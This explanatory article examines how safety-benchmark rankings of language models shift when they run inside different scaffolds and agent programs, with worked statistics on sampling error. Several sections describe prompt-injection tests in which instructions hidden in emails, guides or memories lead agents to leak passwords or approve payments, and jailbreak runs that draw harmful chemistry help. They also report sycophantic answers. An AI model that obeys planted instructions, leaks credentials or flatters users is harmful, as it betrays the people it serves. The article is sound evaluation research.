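# Why safety benchmark rankings flip under small changes to scaffolding

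## What is a safety ranking, and what is a scaffold?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts that evaluators use to test language models for some unwanted behaviour, such as social bias or compliance with dangerous requests. A safety ranking sorts several models by their scores on the same benchmark. The order depends on the models and the questions, and it can also depend on the scaffold, which is the software and prompts around a model that split, repeat, review or route its calls. A chatbot that checks its own draft before replying runs in a scaffold, and so does a coding agent that calls tools and reads the results.

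ARC-AGI-3, a recent capability benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a scaffold can matter. It places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that on the standard setup Astra scored 70.3%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Astra's 100% can't be fairly compared with Fable's 81.2%, because the setups differ and Faisal gives no score for Fable on an adapted one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon has scores on both kinds of setup. It trailed Astra by about 20 points on the standard setup, with 49.8%, and by 2.5 points on an adapted one, with 97.5%.

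ARC Prize calls a scaffold a "harness", and its two harnesses differ mostly in what the model can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* partly attributes an earlier model's trouble learning over time to discarded reasoning and cut-off conversation history. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the adapted one to measure what a model can do with the features its provider built for it, and it labels each result with the harness used.

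Safety benchmarks raise the same problem, but usually only one of the two numbers exists. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) notes that the vast majority of published safety evaluations test a bare model, while developers often deploy models inside scaffolds.

### From responses to a ranking

An item is one test question or prompt in a benchmark. Scoring turns each response into a 1 or a 0. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, who collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, write x<sub>mj</sub> for the scored response of model m to item j, with 1 for the response that the benchmark rewards. The safety score is the share of items that the model handles in the way the benchmark counts as safe:

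S<sub>m</sub> = (x<sub>m1</sub> + x<sub>m2</sub> + … + x<sub>mn</sub>) / n

A model that handles 450 of 500 items safely scores 90%. The difference between two safety scores is measured in percentage points (pp), so scores of 90% and 84% differ by 6 pp.

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the judgment goes into deciding which responses earn a 1. For a multiple-choice item, a program extracts the chosen letter and compares it with a key. Free text needs a judge, and benchmarks specify different ones. In the suite that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, one benchmark matches strings in the response, another uses a trained classifier, and several use a second language model. A single benchmark can also have more than one scoring rule. Gringras scored TruthfulQA by exact match on multiple-choice answers, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used BLEURT-20, a learned metric that compares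 a written answer with reference answers. The two studies' TruthfulQA scores are therefore not interchangeable.

A configuration is everything an evaluator sets besides the model and the test items: the scaffold, the prompt template, the sampling settings, the answer format and the scoring rule. A safety score describes a model in a particular configuration, though rankings usually list only the model's name.

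Benchmark results "drive leaderboards, release decisions, and marketing", Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write. Developers publish many of them in model cards (some companies say system cards), the documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and the safeguards around them. Buyers probably see safety scores mostly through leaderboards and marketing. Gringras points out that the bias, truthfulness and similar benchmarks in model cards call the model directly. The published scores are therefore for a configuration that a buyer planning to build an agent does not intend to use.

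### The benchmarks that recur

Six sets of items come up repeatedly in research on this subject.

- BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups and covers nine dimensions of bias. In its ambiguous items the passage does not settle the question and the safe choice is "unknown"; in the others the passage does contain the answer, and a model that retreats to "unknown" gets the item wrong.
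- TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which tempt a model to repeat a popular misconception. In the version called MC1, exactly one of the listed options is true.
- XSTest and OR-Bench test whether a model refuses the right things. Gringras combined 250 XSTest prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe, with 250 harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset. A language model then judged whether each response answered or refused as it should.
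- The model-written sycophancy items come from a collection of evaluations that Anthropic generated with language models. A user expresses a strong opinion and then asks a question, and the safe choice is the option that resists the pressure to agree.
- HarmBench contains harmful requests. A refusal generally counts as safe, and a language model does the judging.
- Anthropic Red Team is a collection of attacks that people wrote while trying to draw harmful answers out of Anthropic's models. A safe response withholds the harmful content.

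"Safe" means something different for nearly every benchmark on this list. On HarmBench, a model can raise its score by refusing more. On the XSTest and OR-Bench mix, 375 of the 500 prompts call for an answer, so a model that refused everything would score 25% and one that answered everything, including dangerous requests, would score 75%. Gringras therefore treats the results for each benchmark as primary and their average only as a summary index. Any claim that one model is "safer" than another likewise needs to name the benchmark.

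### Direct prompting and three scaffolds

Gringras's study is useful for seeing what scaffolds do, because it ran the same six models on the same items with and without them and analysed 60,112 scored responses. An invented item on BBQ's pattern will serve to follow the steps:

> A 24-year-old and a 61-year-old both called the help desk on Monday. Who could not work out the new software? (A) The 24-year-old. (B) The 61-year-old. (C) Cannot be determined.

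The passage does not say who had the trouble, so C is the safe answer and B is the stereotype.

Direct prompting is a single call to the model without a scaffold. The benchmark's instructions go into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), and the item goes into the user's message. The model replies "C", and a program reads the letter and scores the item 1. The model has no tools and no second attempt. Evaluators measure a scaffold's effect against this baseline.

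ReAct alternates reasoning with action. The model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds in Gringras's version. The tools were a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad. On the help-desk item, the model might reason that it needs evidence about who struggled, search the passage for the word "software", find it only in the question itself, and answer C. The scaffold calls the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct records with data on tool calls contain one. In the other three-quarters, ReAct was just one call with longer instructions, which matters when interpreting its small average effect on safety scores.

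In the multi-agent critic scaffold, a primary agent answers the item, and a critic, which is the same model under a different system prompt, checks the answer, mainly for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The primary agent may then revise once. If its first answer to the help-desk item was B, the critic can point out that the passage gives no reason to single out the older caller, and the agent can change its answer to C. Before collecting data, Gringras predicted that the critic would also push models towards refusing harmless prompts, which lowers scores on XSTest and OR-Bench.

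In the map step of map-reduce, the model receives a general-purpose instruction to break the question into sub-questions, and separate calls, the workers, answer one each. In the reduce step, a final call, the reducer, combines their answers. For the help-desk item, one worker might get "What does the passage say about each caller?" and another "Which caller is more likely to struggle with new software?" The second worker sees neither the passage nor option C, and an honest answer about likelihood may well point to the 61-year-old. Only the reducer receives the original question with its three options, and it has to turn the workers' replies into a letter.

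Gringras kept the item text and model version the same across all four configurations, and set the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for every model that allows it. The system prompts differed, however. ReAct and most map-reduce calls add text to the benchmark's instructions, while the critic and the map-reduce call that splits the question replace them. The comparison therefore measures each scaffold together with its wording, and Gringras says the study cannot separate the two. The scaffolds are simple default versions, without the document retrieval and custom prompts of a commercial product, so the results for map-reduce describe only the version tested.

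### Rank reversals, observed and true

A rank reversal occurs when model A scores above model B in one configuration and below it in another. The ARC-AGI-3 figures for Fable and Astra do not establish a reversal because they don't include both models' scores in both configurations. ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra come closer, although they compare reasoning-effort levels within one model. The "max" level beat the "high" level by 62.7% to 54.8% on the standard harness, but "high" beat "max" by 99.9% to 98.6% on the adapted harness. The second gap is only 1.3 points, and a rerun might well close or reverse it.

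That doubt applies to every reversal in a table of scores, because a safety score is an estimate of a true rate. The true rate is the share of safe responses the model would give, in that configuration, over the whole population of items from which the benchmark is a sample. A true reversal is a change of order in the true rates. An observed reversal is a change of order in the scores, which chance can produce even when the true rates keep their order.

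Two models with similar safety rates can swap ranks by chance, even when the scaffold has no effect. Suppose model A's true rate is 91% and model B's is 90%, both in direct prompting and inside a scaffold. An evaluator tests each model on 500 fresh items in each configuration. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the true rate, is √(p(1−p)/n), or about 1.3 percentage points (pp) here. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.9 pp, nearly twice the real gap. Model B will therefore score higher in a given configuration about 28% of the time, and the order will differ between the two configurations in nearly two comparisons out of five. With true rates of 93% and 87%, the order would reverse in far less than one comparison in a hundred.

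Gringras calculates that, with 500 items per group and a baseline of 90%, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 pp in one model's score on one benchmark. Gringras notes that this figure is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes independent observations. Each model answers the same items in every configuration, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard set of items partly cancels out of the comparison. Even so, when two models 1 or 2 pp apart on a few hundred items swap places, there is little reason to believe that anything about them has changed.

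A true reversal requires the scaffold to affect the two models differently. If it lowered every model's true rate by 7 pp, the order would stay the same. Suppose instead that A starts at 90% and B at 86%, and the scaffold lowers A's rate by 7 pp and B's by only 1 pp. A falls to 83% and B to 85%, and the order reverses because the difference between the two effects (6 pp) exceeds A's original lead (4 pp). The part of a scaffold's effect that varies between models is called the model-by-scaffold interaction. On the sycophancy items, Gringras found it large enough that the same scaffold moved some models up and others down.

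## Does changing the scaffold change the order of the models?

Changing the scaffold sometimes changes the order of the models, but fewer of these changes are reliable than a table of scores would suggest. Gringras's study has complete data for five models, which make ten pairs. Comparing each pair's order under direct prompting with its order in each of three scaffolds gives thirty comparisons. The order reverses in nine of them, but eight of those reversals could easily be sampling error. A firmer reversal involves the study's sixth model, and tests on tool-using agents contain a few more.

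### How the study worked

The six models were the February 2026 versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each answered 2,617 items from BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy set, and the mix of XSTest and OR-Bench, once with direct prompting and once in each of the three scaffolds.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. Registration makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results, and there were many to pick from, since the plan lists 29 analytic choices that a researcher could vary. The study departed from the plan in places. The items registered as a sycophancy test turned out to test knowledge about AI models, so Gringras kept them as a control and added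 real sycophancy items in an addendum. Gringras also added Mistral Large 2 after registration and replaced the registered regression with a simpler one. One of the four registered hypotheses concerned whether scaffolds affect models differently, but none concerned rank order.

A program scored the multiple-choice answers, which made up about 81% of the responses. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the rest, all from the XSTest and OR-Bench mix. A program first stripped these responses of scaffold traces and anything that identified the model, so that a long agent transcript would not bias the judgment.

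Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were the 2,000 sycophancy responses recorded for Gemini 3 Pro, which had come from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro therefore has scores on only three benchmarks, and its overall score can't be ranked with those of the other five models.

### Average effects

Pooled over all models and benchmarks, the safety score was 75.9% under direct prompting, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 percentage points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is one additional unsafe answer for every 14 items. Part of this drop probably occurs because most map-reduce workers never see the answer options.

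Gringras ran an equivalence test on the two small effects, which tests whether an effect is too small to matter rather than whether it differs from zero. Gringras set the limit at 2 pp in either direction, resampled the items 2,000 times, and counted a scaffold as equivalent to direct prompting if the middle 90% of the resulting estimates stayed within the limit. That range was -1.2 to -0.3 pp for ReAct and -1.4 to -0.3 pp for the critic. Both effects are therefore statistically distinguishable from zero but negligible by the registered standard.

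That conclusion applies only to the averages, which combine effects that partly cancel. The critic lowered scores on BBQ by about 7.6 pp and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1 pp. ReAct barely changed scores on the three multiple-choice benchmarks but lowered them by 5.2 pp on the XSTest and OR-Bench mix. Only four of the twelve combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test.

The effect also differed between models. The critic raised Llama 4's overall score by 3.8 pp and lowered those of GPT-5.2 and Mistral by 3.9 pp each. Gringras tested whether the scaffolds had the same effect on every model and rejected that hypothesis (p < 10<sup>-94</sup>), with or without Opus in the data. Gringras defends the 2 pp limit partly by arguing that it is smaller than the spread between models on any of the benchmarks. But rankings depend on the gaps between neighbouring models, and under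 direct prompting GPT-5.2 led Mistral by only 0.5 pp.

### The order of the five models

Gringras reports each model's safety score under direct prompting and how much that score changes in each scaffold. Adding the two gives the following order, with scores in per cent.

| Rank | Direct prompting | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opus 4.6 (85.2) | Opus 4.6 (83.2) | Opus 4.6 (83.9) | Opus 4.6 (69.7) |
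| 2 | GPT-5.2 (73.4) | GPT-5.2 (72.6) | DeepSeek (70.8, tied) | Llama 4 (67.9) |
| 3 | Mistral (72.9) | DeepSeek (71.2) | Llama 4 (70.8, tied) | Mistral (66.8) |
| 4 | DeepSeek (70.2) | Mistral (70.1) | GPT-5.2 (69.5) | GPT-5.2 (66.5) |
| 5 | Llama 4 (67.0) | Llama 4 (69.4) | Mistral (69.0) | DeepSeek (55.1) |

Opus stays first in every column. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 climbs from fifth to second and GPT-5.2 drops from second to fourth. Llama 4 climbs mostly because the other four models lost between 6 and 16 pp, while its own score rose by 0.9 pp. The order also changes under the two scaffolds that passed the equivalence test. With the critic, the order of the four models below Opus nearly reverses, because shifts of about 4 pp in opposite directions are enough to reorder models that started within 6.4 pp of one another.

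A pair of models is concordant if the same model ranks higher in both configurations and discordant if their order reverses. When ReAct is compared with direct prompting, nine of the ten pairs are concordant and one is discordant. With the critic, five are concordant, four are discordant and one is tied. With map-reduce, six are concordant and four are discordant.

Each score rests on roughly 2,600 items, which gives it a standard error of about 0.9 pp. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 1.3 pp, so a lead needs to exceed about 2.5 pp to be clear of sampling error at the usual 95% level. (Both models answered the same items, which probably makes the real margin somewhat narrower.) A secure reversal needs a clear lead in both configurations. These are the nine discordant pairs, with a negative lead where the first model has fallen behind:

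| Scaffold | Pair | Lead under direct prompting (pp) | Lead in the scaffold (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Mistral over DeepSeek | 2.7 | -1.1 |
| Critic | GPT-5.2 over DeepSeek | 3.2 | -1.3 |
| Critic | GPT-5.2 over Llama 4 | 6.4 | -1.3 |
| Critic | Mistral over DeepSeek | 2.7 | -1.8 |
| Critic | Mistral over Llama 4 | 5.9 | -1.8 |
| Map-reduce | GPT-5.2 over Mistral | 0.5 | -0.3 |
| Map-reduce | GPT-5.2 over Llama 4 | 6.4 | -1.4 |
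| Map-reduce | Mistral over Llama 4 | 5.9 | -1.1 |
| Map-reduce | DeepSeek over Llama 4 | 3.2 | -12.8 |

Only the last pair passes on both sides. In most of the others, the scaffold erased a lead without clearly creating a new one. For example, GPT-5.2's lead over Llama 4 shrank by 7.7 pp under the critic. That is about twice what sampling error could plausibly produce, so the critic almost certainly changed how the two compare, but it is still unknown which is safer with the critic. Opus's first place under map-reduce is also less secure than it looks, because its lead over the second model fell from 11.8 pp to 1.8 pp.

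Even the reversal between DeepSeek and Llama 4 depends on which benchmarks go into the average. About a fifth of the items test sycophancy, and Llama 4 did very badly on them under direct prompting. Without those items, Llama 4 is slightly ahead of DeepSeek under direct prompting (about 80% to 79%), and map-reduce widens its lead. Gringras advises against basing deployment decisions on a composite score, citing a generalizability coefficient whose confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88.

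Dropping the sycophancy items also allows Gemini 3 Pro to be included again, and its comparison with Opus gives the firmest reversal in the study. On the three remaining benchmarks, Opus scores about 94% under direct prompting and Gemini 89.6%. Under map-reduce, Opus falls to about 79% while Gemini scores 90.4%. Both gaps are well beyond sampling error. Some of Gemini's responses are missing because Gringras excluded empty ones, but there are too few to undo the reversal, however they are scored. Opus therefore ranks first in every configuration only among the five models with complete data.

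### Opposite shifts on sycophancy

Ranking the models on a single benchmark avoids the problem of the mix of benchmarks. The sycophancy items are the most interesting case because map-reduce moved the models so far apart. Under direct prompting, Opus resisted the user's opinion on 49.0% of items, GPT-5.2 on 42.5%, DeepSeek on 34.6%, Mistral on 32.2% and Llama 4 on 11.0%. ReAct and the critic changed individual scores by up to 6.8 percentage points but did not change this order.

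Under map-reduce, Opus lost 16.8 percentage points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. The new order is GPT-5.2 (45.8%), Mistral (33.4%), Opus (32.2%), DeepSeek (30.4%) and Llama 4 (29.8%). The pooled score only moved from 33.8% to 34.2%, so the average doesn't show the effect of map-reduce on sycophancy in individual models.

Seven of the ten pairs of models keep the same order under direct prompting and map-reduce, and three reverse. With about 500 items per model, a lead of less than about 6 percentage points could be sampling error. Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points under direct prompting, just above that threshold, and trailed it by 13.6 points under map-reduce. Opus also fell behind Mistral, but by only 1.2 points, and Mistral and DeepSeek swapped places with small gaps under both methods. The evidence that Opus lost first place is therefore reasonably good, but its exact rank below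 GPT-5.2 is unknown.

Llama 4 gained the most, 18.8 pp, but stayed last because it had started 21 pp behind the next model. Whether a scaffold changes the ranking therefore depends on the gaps between models as well as the size of its effect, and an effect of 3 or 4 pp can reorder models with close scores.

### Limits of the study

The scaffolds are default versions, so the results, particularly for map-reduce, may not carry over to other software. In a small pilot with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 pp. A map-reduce chain built in LangChain, a widely used agent framework, lowered it by 4 pp on the same items, though its workers also saw the original question. DeepSeek's fall to last place could well be specific to the main study's version of map-reduce. Gringras likens the study's ReAct scaffold more to a step-by-step reasoning prompt than to a working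 agent.

All four benchmarks consist of questions, so they measure what a model answers, but for an agent with access to files, email or payments, its actions matter more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released newer models than the ones tested, and the study doesn't show whether scaffolds would affect those in the same way.

Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that ranked first, so the prompts and answer-extraction rules may suit Opus. When Gringras reran the analysis without Opus, map-reduce still lowered the pooled score, by 5.6 pp instead of 7.3 pp, while the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant. The rerun is a sensible check on the average effects, but it can't show whether Opus's own scores, which the ranking depends on, are too high. Gringras points out that a pipeline biased towards Opus should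 have helped it in every configuration, yet Opus suffered the largest overall loss under map-reduce. This makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a pipeline could favour Opus under direct prompting in particular. The sycophancy items may also favour Opus, because an earlier Claude model wrote them.

Gringras asks for an independent team to replicate the study using a pipeline built with a different model, but none seems to have done so yet. *ClawSafety* (2026), a test of attacks on agents through email, web pages and add-on instructions, presents its results as confirming and extending Gringras's. However, it compares scaffolds using only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in an agent program called OpenClaw and 48.6% of the time in another called Nanobot. This supports the claim that scaffolds change safety scores, but results from one model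 can't show whether they change rankings.

### Agents that use tools

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a ranking test on tool-using agents. It ran four models in three agent programs, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, on 128 simulated jobs. Each job pairs an ordinary request with a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent has to read, such as a configuration guide, an email or a stored memory. The agent has working tools and mock services, so it can actually leak a fake password or approve a payment. Every job ran three times from a fresh start. GPT-5.4 then judged from the full record whether the attack had succeeded. Its judgments agreed with fixed rule-based checks in about 90% of a sample of cases.

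The table gives the attack success rate, so a lower number is safer.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

MiniMax M3 is the safest model in OpenClaw and Hermes, and GLM-5.2 is the safest in Nanobot. Bai and colleagues highlight this change of first place, and it holds up well between OpenClaw, where MiniMax leads by 23.5 pp, and Nanobot, where GLM leads by 14.2 pp. Both leads are nearly three standard errors or more, even on the cautious assumption that the three runs of each job count as one observation. On that assumption, MiniMax's 9 pp lead in Hermes is within sampling error. GLM completed 93% of the legitimate requests in Nanobot, so its low figure there does not come from failing at the work.

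The rest of the order is steadier. Kimi K2.6 is last in all three programs, though only by 0.2 pp in Hermes. DeepSeek and GLM change places between OpenClaw and the other two programs, but their gap in OpenClaw is less than 1 pp. When the programs are compared two at a time, 14 of the 18 pairs of models are in the same order in both programs.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the programs differ in how they present a message's source and authority. In one job, GLM gave away newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot. The researchers note that single examples like this do not establish a cause. Nanobot does not seem to be safer in general. All four of their models resisted attacks better in Nanobot than in OpenClaw, but *ClawSafety*, which used different attacks, found the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

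Bai and colleagues had no direct-prompting baseline. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, did include one. They gave four OpenAI models 50 requests to make a chemical more harmful, first without a scaffold and then inside five agent scaffolds designed for scientific work. One of their tests used PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request in the light of the model's replies. They report changes from the bare model and do not rank the models, but adding the changes to the baselines gives these attack success rates:

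| Setting | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 is by far the easiest of the four models to attack. Inside CACTUS, it is safer than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, by 24 and 30 percentage points. With 50 requests, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of more than about 19 points, so these two reversals are probably real, though Lee and colleagues ran the attack only once because of its cost. GPT-5.2 stays last in the other four scaffolds. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna swap places in those four, but the gaps are too small to distinguish from sampling error with 50 requests. GPT-6-Luna is the safest or joint safest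 in every row.

The gap between 2% and 60% for GPT-5.5 is perhaps more worrying than any change of rank. Someone choosing between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna on the bare-model results would see no difference, but inside CACTUS one complies more than twice as often as the other. The effect is also uneven when nobody rewords the request. DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's harmful compliance rate from 2% to 72% but did not change GPT-6-Luna's.

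Several other studies vary the agent program without settling whether the order of the models changes. *HarnessSafe* (2026) compares seven combinations of model and program, but most of the models change along with the program, so a low score could come from either. *ANCHOR* (2026) moved several models to OpenClaw and found that none refused harmful tasks in either program, so refusal rates could not separate them. Its harm-severity scores rose in OpenClaw, from 60.7 to 71.0 for GLM-4.5 and from 57.7 to 70.7 for Qwen3-235B, leaving the two in the same order but almost level. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran six models in three commercial-grade frameworks, but it scored whether the agent called the right tools and answered correctly, which is closer to a test of competence than of safety.

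Research on agents' capabilities has gone further in measuring how well model rankings hold up when the scaffold changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks of tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. It defines inter-scaffold reliability as the degree to which two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the relative standing of the same models on the same tasks. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and equals the variation between models that both scaffolds would show, divided by the sum of that shared variation and the variation specific to one scaffold.

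The estimates range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A change of scaffold could reorder the models almost completely on Online-Mind2Web but would preserve most of the order on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are imprecise because Hardy and colleagues had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58, but the interval for CORE-Bench Hard starts at 0.63, so some benchmarks are probably much more vulnerable to reordering than others. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for safety benchmarks.

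## What inside a scaffold moves the scores?

The largest shifts in Gringras's study seem to come from changes in the text the model receives. Map-reduce withholds the answer options from the worker calls, and a critic's instructions can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Extra calls and longer reasoning matter much less. Gringras tested these explanations in follow-up experiments, most of them on a few hundred items.

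### Lost answer options

An item from the bias benchmark *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows what map-reduce can lose. The passage describes a book club with two organisers, aged 78 and 22, and the question is who was forgetful. The short version of the passage doesn't contain the answer. The long version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names. The options are the two people and one of ten expressions of uncertainty, such as "cannot be determined".

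One map-reduce decomposition that Gringras describes asks first for the relevant information in the passage and then for the answer. The second worker might therefore receive only "Who was forgetful?" and would have to say, unprompted, that it can't tell. If it names the 78-year-old instead, the reducer may well accept that answer, even though the reducer receives the full item.

To check how often the options disappear, Gringras recorded the input to 723 map-reduce calls by DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and searched for option markers, meaning a letter in parentheses or the word "Choices:". Markers appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call, though some of the items had no options to begin with. They appeared in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. Keywords from the system prompt appeared in every worker's input.

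These counts show that the options go missing, but not whether the loss affects scores. To test this, Gringras ran a version of map-reduce that adds the options to every worker's prompt and tells the worker to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA items. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct prompting | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
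|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Mistral | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| DeepSeek | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The last column shows the gain from restoring the options divided by the original loss. For Opus, that is 29 answers out of 32. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 75% to 103% for Opus and 4% to 67% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 lost only 15 answers, so its zero is especially uncertain.

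Restoring the options also undoes most of the change in rank. Llama 4 is last under direct prompting, but under ordinary map-reduce it rises to third and leads DeepSeek by 21 percentage points. With the options restored, that lead shrinks to 1 point and Mistral moves back above Llama 4. The order then matches the order under direct prompting, except for the near-tie between Llama 4 and DeepSeek. Missing options therefore probably explain much of DeepSeek's fall behind Llama 4, the clearest reversal among the five models in the main study.

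The test has some weaknesses. It was a separate run, and it changed the workers' prompts in two ways, by adding the options and by telling the workers to consider them. Any part of the score drop that it did not recover could have several causes, including the loss of other parts of the item. It also covers only the two benchmarks where map-reduce lowered scores the most.

Losing answer options doesn't always lower a score. Gringras's control items, which test factual knowledge about AI models, are also multiple choice, but their pooled score fell by only 0.8 pp under map-reduce. Although 30.9% of the answers switched between right and wrong, the switches almost cancelled out.

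### User opinions in the sub-questions

Missing options can't easily explain the sycophancy results, in which map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 pp and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 pp. Gringras looked for an explanation in the details that the sub-questions kept from the original item. A sycophancy item typically introduces a user with a political leaning or a strong opinion before asking the question. Only some sub-questions repeat those details.

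Gringras searched 2,483 sets of sub-questions for mentions of the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions. Opus's sub-questions mentioned at least one of these on 50.4% of items, and Llama 4's did on 25.8%. The next table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct prompting, all items | Map-reduce, user's views left out | Map-reduce, user's views repeated |
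|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Compared with direct prompting, Opus scored about the same when the sub-questions left out the user's views and much worse when they repeated them. Llama 4 scored much better when the sub-questions left out the views and about the same when they repeated them. This pattern would shift the two models' scores in opposite directions.

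This is only a correlation, however. The models wrote their own sub-questions, and they may have mentioned politics mainly on political items, where they might have been more sycophantic anyway. DeepSeek doesn't fit the pattern especially well, because its sub-questions repeated the user's views most often (58.0% of items), yet its score fell by only 4.2 pp. A better test would delete the user's views from the sub-questions and rerun the same items, but Gringras did not do this.

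### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

A worker that doesn't receive the answer options is answering an open-ended question, so Gringras also tested answer format separately. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They answered each form once with direct prompting and once in a chain of four calls that all contained the full question, for a total of 4,400 responses.

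Scores on all three safety benchmarks were higher in open-ended form, by 4.8 pp on BBQ (94.3% to 99.2%, both rounded), 5.7 pp on TruthfulQA and 19.6 pp on sycophancy (33.7% to 53.3%). On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge that Gringras included for comparison, open-ended scores were 9.2 pp lower. The score on the AI-knowledge items was 1.0 pp lower, but there were only ten items, and the 95% interval runs from -16 to +15 pp.

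The MMLU result is roughly what one would expect if recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. Part of the gap comes from questions that make little sense without their answer options. When Gringras removes three items whose wording refers to the options, the gap under direct prompting narrows from 8.8 to 6.0 percentage points.

Models do better on BBQ in open-ended form, but their ability to hedge explains little of the gap. Hedging is the right response to an ambiguous passage, and only about a fifth of the gap comes from ambiguous items. On the items whose passage contains the answer, the score rose from 91.1% to 99.3%.

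On sycophancy, the change of format also changes which model ranks first:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 leads Opus by 15 points in multiple choice and trails it by 15 points in open-ended form. Gringras suggests this may be because a multiple-choice item shows the model the sycophantic answer among the options, whereas in open-ended form the model has to write its own answer without seeing that one. This could affect some models more than others, though the experiment doesn't test it.

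The reversal is less certain than it appears from the two 15-point leads. There are only 70 sycophancy items, and each lead is slightly less than two standard errors if the two runs of each item count as one observation. More importantly, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% under direct prompting on the main study's 500 sycophancy items, which were also multiple choice, so GPT-5.2's multiple-choice lead may be specific to this smaller set. The 30-point difference between the two models' gains is harder to attribute to chance.

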